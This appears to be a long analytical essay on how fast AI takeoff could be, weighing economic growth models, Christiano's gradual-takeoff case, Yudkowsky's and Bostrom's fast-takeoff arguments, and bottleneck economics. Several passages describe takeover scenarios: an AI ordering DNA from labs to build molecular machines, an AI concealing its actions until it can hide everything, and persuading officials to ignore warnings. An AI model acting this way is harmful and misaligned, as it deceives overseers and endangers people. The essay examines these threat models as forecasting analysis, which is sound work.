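More recent evidence suggests that technology may not even grow exponentially. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour don't explain, grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tests this assumption against an additive model, in which productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year.

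They set American productivity in 1947 at 1 and found that it had since risen by about 0.025 a year. That is 2.5% growth at the start, 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity has doubled, and 1% after 60. When they fitted both models to the years from 1947 to 1983 and projected them to 2019, the exponential model overshot and the additive one stayed close to the actual path. In a longer test on American data from 1890 to 2022, the probability of the additive model approached 1 even when they had initially favoured the exponential one. Most of the 23 countries they studied showed the same pattern, with ten-year forecast errors 30% to 60% larger for the exponential model.

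Linear growth lengthens doubling times, which counts against the view that acceleration will resume by itself. But the increments can change. In the United States they more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, which neither model could have predicted from earlier data. A jump followed by decades of linear growth looks more like a series of transitions than a smooth hyperbola.

The additive pattern also doesn't show what would happen if the world suddenly had far more researchers, because Jones and colleagues model the path of productivity directly, without measuring the research effort behind it. Their finding is good evidence about growth under familiar conditions but much weaker evidence about an economy in which AI does most of the research.

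### How AI could repair the loop

Machines that do the work of people would restore the link between output and the size of the workforce, which falling birth rates broke. The economy could spend extra output on building more machines, just as extra food once supported more people. Some of these machines would look for new ideas, which would raise output further and pay for more machines. Rising incomes led people to have fewer children, but they would not slow the building of machines in the same way.

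Full automation could speed up growth even if productivity kept rising by constant amounts. Suppose machines do all the work and output is proportional to their number. Each machine produces output worth a third of its cost each year, a quarter of output pays for new machines, and 5% of existing machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 1/3 × 1/4 − 5%, or 3.3% a year, and so does output. If productivity doubles, growth rises to 11.7%. Today, better technology raises output per worker, but the population doesn't grow in response. In the machine economy, each improvement permanently raises the workforce's growth rate. Steady additions to productivity would therefore make growth superexponential, although output would stay finite at every date.

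*A note on historical economic growth* points out that most mainstream growth models predict explosive growth once machines have taken over both research and the production of goods. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would probably be enough. He adds that growth could start to accelerate before automation is complete if automation proceeds faster than in the past. This argument doesn't depend on world output having followed a hyperbola since 10,000 BC, though he thinks it would be somewhat weaker without that support.

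The machine economy might still take a long time to accelerate. If productivity rose by 0.025 a year, as it did in post-war America, it would take more than a century to double from its present level. Growth would therefore rise from 3.3% to 11.7% within a few decades only if AI also made research much faster.

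## The case for gradual takeoff

Christiano thinks growth will accelerate well before machines can do all the work, because companies will put less capable AI to use first. He made this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which introduced the four-year test for gradual takeoff. The argument is about how people develop and sell technology, so it doesn't depend on world output having followed a hyperbola.

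### Slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano assumes that a somewhat worse version of any AI is easier to build than the AI itself, so somebody will probably build it earlier, and that this version would change the world almost as much. A weaker AI that raises growth to perhaps 50% should therefore come before one that can make the world economy double in a year, and Christiano expected years to pass between the two. Still weaker systems would already have raised growth to 10% and then 20%. He finds it implausible that growth would jump from 3% to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

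Competition strengthens the first premise. Christiano argued that if a company can raise a sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it. The earlier investors would have made "absurd profits" for six months. Since many firms look for such opportunities, we should expect one of them to invest.

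Suppose spending on the largest training run doubles every six months. Four years before a $100 billion system, the largest run would have cost about $400 million. For economic output to double in those four years, the $400 million system and its successors would have to raise growth to an average of 19% a year. Competition makes it likely that companies will sell these weaker systems, but not that the systems will be useful enough to raise growth that much.

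Christiano thinks the history of technology supports gradual takeoff, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. There were strong reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be a sudden jump, and he said that comparably strong reasons to expect one in AI would have more or less persuaded him. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists chess engines, computers and ships among Christiano's examples of steady improvement. Yudkowsky's examples of sudden success include Bitcoin, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Both lists could be much longer, so they don't settle much.

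Christiano considers human evolution the most serious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours but have never built anything like a civilisation. If the AI just before human-level AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and takeoff would probably be fast. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every version useful. He therefore thinks the AI just before human-level AI would be nothing like a chimpanzee and, if it had existed in 2018, could have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else.

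Christiano answers several other arguments for fast takeoff similarly. Before an AI that is very good at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Today's AI takes a long time to deploy and very powerful AI might take almost none, but AI in between should take an intermediate time. These replies make it likely that intermediate systems will exist, but they don't show how long the intermediate period will last. Yudkowsky, who thinks AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month or even an hour, complained that Christiano was treating "before" as five years before, when it could mean five days. This is a good objection, and the two mostly disagree about the length of that period.

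### The world before the most powerful systems

Astral Codex Ten points out that if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, AI has a larger effect at every earlier date in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one, because it has been changing the world for years instead of arriving all at once. Yudkowsky objected to describing this as AI having an impact "sooner". People who expect a gradual takeoff often expect superintelligence later, so AI's large effects may also begin later, counting from today.

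Christiano cares most about the state of the world when the most powerful systems appear. He imagined a world where everything was "already going crazy", while he thought other people were imagining a world like that of 2018 in which somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. At 20% annual growth, for example, the economy expands as much in one year as it would in about six years at 3%. Companies, governments and armies would already be using AI nearly as good as the newest model, so the newest model would give its owner a much smaller lead than it would have given in 2018.

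A gradual takeoff would give people some warning. They could test AI that was slightly below human level, see how it behaved and persuade governments to act, instead of having to prepare everything in advance for a system nobody had seen. The drawback, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that competition among many companies and states would shape the outcome, and no single group could control it.

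### How often output has doubled without warning

AI Impacts found its two apparent precedents for fast takeoff in Wikipedia's estimates of world output, which come mostly from DeLong. For each date, the researchers worked out how many years the latest doubling had taken (*n*), then checked whether output had ever doubled in 4*n* years or less before that doubling began.

| Doubling | Length | Earlier doubling within four times that length? | Fast by Christiano's test? |
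|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 6,000 years | No record of one in 24,000 years | Probably |
| 4000–3000 BC | 1,000 years | None in 4,000 years | Yes |
| AD 1300–1600 | 300 years | Yes, in the 1,200 years to AD 1200 | No |

The oldest case is uncertain because the records are sparse. Towards the end of the preceding period, output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and it needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At that pace a doubling would have taken 45,000 years, so AI Impacts thought it unlikely that one had occurred within 24,000 years. The medieval case is nearly an exception, but output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

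The industrial revolution easily passed the test. This supports Christiano's case, but the earliest exception appears to coincide with the beginning of farming. In Hanson's fit too, the change to farming was abrupt and the change to industry was gradual relative to the growth before it. If AI brings a new growth mode, there are only two comparable transitions in history, and the one to farming probably failed the test.

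A single accelerating curve gives much more reason to expect a gradual takeoff than separate growth modes do. In the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, each doubling takes 2^(−*b*) times as long as the last. Output passes Christiano's test if this fraction is at least a quarter, so *b* must be 2 or less. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is well below that limit, so anyone who accepts this curve should expect a gradual takeoff unless AI breaks the pattern.

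### Losing control before growth accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, also argued that world output was the wrong thing to watch. His essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day an AI seizes power, or it could come years earlier, for example when developers deploy a dangerous system they believe is safe.

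Faster growth and loss of control may result from different AI abilities, and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design and test new products, build factories and displace established competitors. They would also need AI cheap enough to replace many workers, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be able to control a political faction from behind the scenes. Suppose AI that can transform the economy arrives in 2030 and takes six years to do it, while AI that can seize power arrives in 2033 and takes two. People would lose control in 2035, a year before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI came first.

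Kokotajlo describes several other ways the world could pass a point of no return before growth accelerates. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to manage AI. Rival powers could keep their best systems secret instead of selling them. An AI might only need to persuade officials to keep ignoring the few researchers warning about it. Regulation could also widen the gap between the point of no return and faster growth. Yudkowsky has said, apparently in earnest, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay only the cars. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. He concludes that output is an unreliable guide to when it will come.

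He supported this with the history of European empires. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't clearly accelerate until later. Christiano replied that Europe was already growing extraordinarily fast. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate was high by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown by 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, whereas typical estimates put the increase closer to 50 times.

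Christiano then gave a modern version of the example, in which American output doubles in 15 years and again in seven, and a cautious observer recognises a new growth mode only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported him less than he had thought, but he still found larger gaps between output and the point of no return plausible.

Output also looks like a poor warning sign in Christiano's version. A 15-year doubling is growth of only 4.7% a year, and a seven-year doubling is 10.4%. Kokotajlo suggested that if a pandemic or recession had come just before, economists could respectably describe the growth as recovery until about the fifth year of the seven-year doubling. The two agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output. Kokotajlo thought the share prices of AI companies would also be better, though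 still not a great measure.

### Steady AI progress and sudden growth

Total output can also be a late warning sign simply because it adds AI to the rest of the economy. If AI accounts for 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%, AI will at first add little to total growth.

| Year | Growth in total output | AI's share at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
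| 3 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 7.9% | 9% |
| 8 | 12% | 17% |
| 9 | 19% | 28% |
| 10 | 30% | 43% |
| 11 | 45% | 60% |
| 12 | 61% | 74% |

AI output doubles every year, but for the first five years the economy as a whole appears only to be growing well. Economic growth then rises from 8% to 61% over the next five years. This is still a gradual takeoff, since total output completes its first four-year doubling early in the eleventh year and never doubles within a single year, because the rest of the economy grows more slowly than AI.

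If AI output grows faster, the four-year doubling may not come first. Let *m* be the factor by which AI output multiplies each year, *A* its current level and *H* the output of everything else. The first one-year doubling begins when

$$mA + 1.03H = 2(A + H), \quad\text{or}\quad A = \frac{0.97}{m-2}\,H$$

Comparing total output at that point with its level four years earlier gives a boundary between gradual and fast takeoff of *m* ≈ 3.2. This is why, in the earlier example, takeoff was gradual when AI output tripled each year but fast when it quadrupled.

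Christiano gave a similar threshold of about three in his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, and thought AI output was then growing faster than that. But he expected takeoff in the real economy to be more gradual than in the model. People and AI are good at different things, so together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, and weaker AI adds more to output than the model allows. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would by itself make takeoff clearly gradual. AI progress also needs chips and large experiments, so doubling research labour would not double research output. And some of AI's recent growth came from rapidly rising investment, which is harder to keep multiplying once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

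He also saw reasons to expect a faster takeoff. AI systems might work mostly on AI research, which employs only a small minority of people. Progress could then speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Adding more AI workers might also become more valuable as the systems improved, which would accelerate AI's contribution to the economy.

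Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% when he wrote *Takeoff speeds*, and in this reply he raised it to 40–50%. Nearly all of the probability was on cases close to the boundary, with less than 10% on a much more abrupt jump, so he had moved less towards Yudkowsky than a reader might infer from the increase. He added that takeoff might be fast on some reasonable measures of output and gradual on others, depending mainly on how they valued AI research.

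### Whether a four-year doubling can still come first

In her essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that even people relatively sceptical of the danger now often expect human-level AI within five or ten years. That would leave little time for a four-year doubling of world output to come first. The table assumes that world output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2026.

| First one-year doubling begins in January | Average growth needed from January 2027 until then |
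|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% |
| 2029 | 37% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2031 | 19% |

Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive in 2028 and double output within a year should expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Even if AI improves smoothly, weaker systems would have had too little time to spread through the economy. A gradual takeoff remains quite possible if superintelligence comes later or takes several years to affect physical production.

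*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a gradual, continuous takeoff is more likely if AI arrives soon. A common reason for thinking so is that a new system would have less spare computing hardware to use at once. Cotra, by contrast, suggests that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect fully automated science to come later, which leaves more time for growth to accelerate beforehand. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the paper's is about AI's abilities and Cotra's is about its effects on the world.

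Davidson draws this distinction in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. Even if progress is continuous, he gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five. A commenter on Eli Dourado's *Heretical Thoughts on AI* similarly argues that if AI has little effect on the economy for some time, this is evidence against a gradual rise in output but doesn't show that AI's abilities will suddenly jump.

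More recent work focuses on what happens after full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that once AI has automated all labour, neither resource limits nor construction delays would hold growth to the few extra percentage points that most economists predict. This supports very fast growth eventually, but it doesn't show that the economy will first double over four years while only partly automated. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more attention to what enormous physical projects would involve, and questions whether they would follow within a few years of automated AI research. If they take longer, there is more time for a four-year doubling to happen first.

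Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now uses a measure that should respond to AI progress sooner than world output does. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts automated coding from how much AI already speeds up programmers, assuming that the speed-up beyond the normal pace grows exponentially. This speed-up is much harder to measure than world output. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI-assisted coding currently runs at twice the normal pace, but he treats 1.04 times as something like a lower bound, and an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of four times.

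Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI systems would earn before they transformed the world. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a gradual takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff would be gradual would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

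## The case for takeoff in hours or days

Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the best-known case that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or hours, though neither said it certainly would. For Bostrom, "far beyond" meant vastly exceeding humanity's combined intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI whose self-improvement had become self-sustaining might take months or years to reach superintelligence, "or days or seconds".

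### Ability, output and seizing power

"Hours or days" can refer to the growth of an AI's ability, the growth of the economy, or the time an AI needs to seize power. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

Bostrom's fast takeoff implies something like an AI's ability doubling every few hours, since even ten doublings in three days means one about every seven hours. But neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky named a quantity that would double that fast, and ability has no agreed unit.

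World output might double in days. Hanson comes closest to predicting this, with one to two weeks in his shortest forecasts.

An AI might also take control of the world within hours, and this need not involve any doubling. A coup can be over in a night even if the army behind it took decades to build. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that he expected everyone to die within seconds. He was describing an event of this kind, which could follow a takeoff of any length.

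### A chain reaction of improvements

Yudkowsky illustrates returns on cognitive reinvestment with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,155 generations. Each doubling took two minutes because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay and the reaction couldn't grow without them. If the prompt neutrons, which appear immediately, had produced the same *k* by themselves, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

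For an AI, prompt gains would come from rewriting its own software or acquiring more existing computers, while gains that require a new chip factory correspond to the delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky expects the prompt gains to be large enough to carry an AI to superintelligence. He says he is not arguing by analogy, though, and he describes two other possible outcomes. If ability grows only with the logarithm of the work invested, a million units of work yield 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those adds about 0.00001 more, so progress fizzles out. If returns resemble those of the world economy, AI improves exponentially but at a manageable pace.

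In 2021 Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear pile to argue against Christiano's claim that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He said that a pile behaves very differently with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than with one of 1.001, although the two numbers are almost equal.

But even just below the threshold, a pile multiplies neutrons supplied from outside. With a steady supply, the neutron level settles in proportion to 1/(1 − *k*), a multiplier of 10 at a *k* of 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out slightly further, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, and Fermi announced in advance which pull would make the reaction self-sustaining. If AI research worked like this, human researchers would provide the outside supply, and AI would multiply their work many times over before the research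 could continue without them. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore suggests some warning, though it could be brief, and nobody understands AI as well as Fermi understood uranium.

### What Bostrom's formula requires

Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that people and the AI itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom uses *crossover* for the point after which the AI contributes more optimisation power than everyone else.

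The formula is close to a definition, so the speed of takeoff depends on how its quantities change as the AI improves. Suppose a human-level AI has just reached the crossover, where its own work adds as much to its ability as the work of outside researchers. The researchers alone would double its ability in a year if recalcitrance stayed the same, and the AI's contribution grows in proportion to its ability. If ability *I* and recalcitrance *R* both start at 1, then *dI*/*dt* = (1 + *I*)/*R*, with time in years.

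| Each time ability doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling | Hundredfold gain | Next tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 7.1 months | 95 years | about 900 years |
| stays the same | 4.9 months | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| halves | 3.5 months | 8.2 months | 3.3 days |

In the last row, growth is hyperbolic and ability approaches infinity at about eight months. The AI takes nearly all of that time to reach a hundred times human level, and only the growth beyond that takes days, so Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff. To fit the first hundredfold gain into a single day, recalcitrance would have to fall about 250-fold just as the AI reached human level.

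Christiano raised the same difficulty in 2021 without using the formula. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when it was about as fast as they were.

A sudden fall in recalcitrance needs a special cause, and Bostrom suggested several. Developers might have everything in place except one key insight. A human-level AI might need so little hardware that its owners could immediately buy far more (a hardware overhang), or it might learn a great deal by reading the internet at machine speed (a content overhang).

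A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, asked why developers would have left such easy gains unused. The participant argued that an AI would probably have read most of the internet to reach human level, and that its developers would have used plenty of hardware if it was cheap and helpful. Current practice supports this objection, since companies train language models on much of the public internet, using very large clusters of chips. Some overhang remains, because the computers that train a system can then run many copies of it.

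*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives reason to expect recalcitrance to rise instead of fall, because returns often diminish as people put more work into improving a system. The steady fall in the cost of computing may reflect growing effort more than any decline in difficulty. Industries with exponentially falling costs have also expanded rapidly, and their production has typically doubled in less time than their costs took to halve.

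### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that minds don't become much harder to improve comes from the history of our own species. He reads the record of brain sizes and tools as showing steady or slightly accelerating progress. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If returns had diminished sharply, other apes should have nearly caught up while our ancestors struggled with the harder steps. Instead, humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence, a lead that none of the millions of poisonous species has over the others in poison.

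Natural selection for intelligence may have intensified over this period, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that genetics limits the size of this effect. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits would usually have disappeared, so those that built the human brain must each have given an appreciable advantage. He allows that sexual selection could have rewarded small gains in intelligence out of proportion to their other uses.

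Our lead over other apes may come mostly from passing a single threshold, such as being able to share and accumulate knowledge, which AI could not pass a second time. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors passed such thresholds but thinks it very unlikely that none remain. For example, people still can't expand their minds onto new hardware or rewrite their own code.

This is reasonable evidence against a sharp rise in difficulty just above human level, but it doesn't tell us how long an AI would need. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection applied fairly constant pressure from outside, whereas a self-improving AI would push harder as it became smarter. If constant pressure produces steady progress, the AI's progress would then be exponential, or faster still if constant pressure produces accelerating progress. In either case, the doubling time could be an hour or ten years. Selection took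 nearly two million years to get from *Homo erectus* to us, so a takeoff in days requires a separate argument about how much faster an AI could work.

### How much faster machines could think

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. At that ratio of ten million to one, a machine would complete a year of human thought in about three seconds. The comparison heavily favors the machine, because one cycle does little and a single thought might need an enormous number of them.

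Yudkowsky doesn't rely much on the argument from faster hardware. He expects better algorithms to matter more, and notes that humans dominate the Earth without having the fastest neurons. He also accepts that a fast-thinking AI might have to wait for physical processes, and jokes about one that takes over the world in four days but complains that it spent twenty thousand subjective years waiting for its proteins to arrive.

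His typical scenario includes a wait of this kind. Once the AI can predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines. A takeover by this route would take days at least.

He argues that thinking is usually the slower part of research, citing the fact that most laboratories close at night. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, but in other fields the equipment sits idle while the researchers sleep. This suggests that people who never slept would speed up many fields. But running a laboratory for 24 hours a day instead of eight only triples the use of its equipment, so this doesn't show that experiments could go thousands of times faster.

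### Why the economy might look normal until the end

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that a shortage of clever ideas is no longer the main limit on economic growth. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time goes on bureaucracy, so AI that designed it in an hour would make little difference. He also expects laboratory prototypes to be far ahead of anything on the market, so the most dangerous system might never have been a product.

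An AI's incentives could make the change more abrupt. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait to act until it was certain it could hide everything. A small gain in ability could then cause a sudden change in behaviour.

A four-year doubling of output would come first only if weaker AI were useful enough to transform the economy, it got past regulators everywhere that mattered, and four years passed before anyone built something much more powerful. Yudkowsky saw no particular reason to expect all three.

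Christiano answered that better factories, robots, solar panels and chips would be enough to raise output, and that some governments might block them but probably not all. The arithmetic supports him, because countries with 5% of world output would add five percentage points to world growth if they doubled their economies in a year. But slow adoption would still delay this, and a delay of a few years is enough for Yudkowsky's argument if takeoff itself is short.

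### One project against the world economy

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether AI could improve itself very quickly, and they debated it again in person in 2011. A central question was whether one project could advance much faster than everyone else.

Hanson's best argument is that a single project contributes only a tiny part of the progress it depends on. As Yudkowsky later described this view, useful techniques would spread among many AI projects, and most of the improvement in any one system would come from other projects. Selling an innovation to thousands of buyers would usually earn more than keeping it secret, and projects that fell behind could catch up cheaply by copying.

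Yudkowsky's reply starts from the same point about copying. He notes that China grew by about 8% a year while Australia grew by 3%, because China could import knowledge that already existed. He contrasts this with our ancestors, who pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because genes don't pass between the species. He thought AI projects might be more like separate species, with secret methods and incompatible designs, so an improvement to one system would be useless to the others.

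He also argued that very fast growth would magnify a small lead. A project seven days ahead of its rival would be less than 3% better if ability doubled every six months, but 128 times as good if ability doubled every day. This is correct, but his case for a single winner therefore depends mostly on his case for speed, as he more or less acknowledges, and can't also be used to show that growth would be fast.

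*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* makes a similar point against Bostrom. One participant wrote that more people might well work on a promising AI, but effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. If outsiders provide 99% of the progress an AI relies on, its own contribution must grow 99-fold just to match theirs.

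By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved a little towards Hanson's view, partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms. He still leaned towards expecting a single winner. He also said that even if many AIs shared their improvements and kept pace with one another, humans might fall behind, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

### After years of steady, expensive progress

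AI companies have made progress by spending rapidly growing sums on compute, whereas in the typical scenario of 2013 an AI achieves large gains from computers it already has or can quickly obtain. Several companies now sell systems of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected. But these systems are much more general than his picture of many specialised tools suggested, and Yudkowsky was already citing the language model GPT-3 as evidence against that picture in 2021.

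Programming gives a more direct comparison. Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI coding assistants would improve gradually from a poor start and would greatly speed up programming before any takeover. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a huge leap in two. Kokotajlo's current estimate of the speed-up from AI-assisted coding is much closer to Christiano's prediction.

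How much steady progress should change anyone's mind depends on how likely each view made it. If Christiano's view gave it a 90% chance and Yudkowsky's gave it 50%, seeing it would shift the odds between them by less than a factor of two. Christiano complained in the exchange that Yudkowsky predicted extraordinary events at the end but nothing distinctive beforehand. That makes Yudkowsky's position hard to refute, but it also gives him little credit when progress surprises people.

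Yudkowsky replies that no AI has yet crossed the threshold. He expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with a border between the two that "need not be wide". Today's systems help to write the software for their successors, and progress has neither stopped nor exploded, so the border looks rather wide. But people still direct the work, and he could say that the systems would still be stuck without them.

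Protein folding also counts somewhat against him. He had suggested that if an AI could solve protein structure prediction by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. By 2021 he considered DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. A superintelligence might do far more with the same knowledge than AlphaFold 2, which is a specialised program, but going from predicting structures to building the technology was evidently harder than this part of the scenario suggested.

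Yudkowsky argued that if an AI needs a vast amount of hardware because its algorithms are poor, better algorithms would bring larger gains. This is his side's best reply to the objection that AI progress has relied on heavy use of compute. An AI that found a method a hundred times more efficient could use it on the computers its developers had already bought. Reliance on compute is therefore weaker evidence against a sudden jump than it first appears, but somebody would still have to show that such a large improvement was available and that an AI could find and test it within hours.

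AI now looks unlikely to go from human to vastly superhuman ability within hours, and a transition over months seems much easier to defend. Steady progress is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could seize power in hours, since a takeover could follow years of gradual improvement.

Sarma and colleagues (2026) still treat the speed of capability gains as one of the main disagreements in AI forecasting. They recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extrapolate trends, and they consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator. This acceleration should become visible before AI can sustain its own progress if takeoff resembles Fermi's pile, but there may be no visible sign beforehand if a single insight takes an AI across the threshold in one step.

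## The case that bottlenecks keep growth near normal

Many economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly for decades, even if AI keeps improving very quickly. Charles Jones of Stanford University thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But his *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period without changing the long-run rate. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as they had in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. In Jones's pessimistic reading, past inventions may only have stopped growth from falling, and AI could be the next invention that keeps it at 2%.

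Some forecasts for the next decade are also modest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Even with the higher figure, an economy growing at 3% a year would double in 19 years instead of 23.

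### Infinite progress on one task

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the bottleneck argument to AI in 2017, treating AI as the latest form of automation. When machines make a task much cheaper, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it. Further progress on that task then matters less, and the tasks that haven't improved account for more of total cost. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Computing has become vastly cheaper since the 1980s, but Jones shows that information technology still makes up only about 3% to 4.5% of American output.

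A simple example has two equally important tasks, with productivities *a* and *b*. Output is their harmonic mean:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/a + 1/b}$$

The same formula gives the average speed of a journey from the speeds over each half of the distance. Someone who covers the first half instantly still needs the usual time for the second, so the average speed only doubles. Likewise, if both tasks start at 1 and only the first improves, output cannot more than double.

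| Productivity of the first task | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |

If productivity in the first task doubles every year, output grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 3% in the fifth. The economy can therefore have a long doubling time even when AI has a short one.

The example assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone who did the first task moves to the second and does it equally well, output quadruples. But this is still a one-off gain, and growth afterwards depends on how fast people improve at the second task.

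Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for making a share *s* of the economy infinitely productive while everything else stays the same:

$$\text{output multiplies by}\quad \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In the example above, *s* and σ both equal one half. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of American output, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third.

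| Infinitely productive part | Gain if σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 14% | 50% | 240% |

They prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives a gain of about 18% for cognitive work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure from the published version of Jones's essay, in which replacing all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of all inputs, raises output by 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

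The gain depends heavily on σ and becomes infinite when σ is 1 or more. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the related elasticity between capital and labour, which would put the gain from cognitive automation at 31% to 50%. The gain also depends on whether workers can move to other jobs. If displaced office workers doubled the supply of physical labour, the gain with a σ of 0.3 would be about 48%. These percentage gains are small compared with a world economy that doubles every year, but some are several times the headline figure.

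### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also ask what happens as machines take over more tasks. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. For private business as a whole, people's share of the tasks fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity.

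They call this measurement "heroic", and the results depend on it. Their main estimate is that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers improve at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

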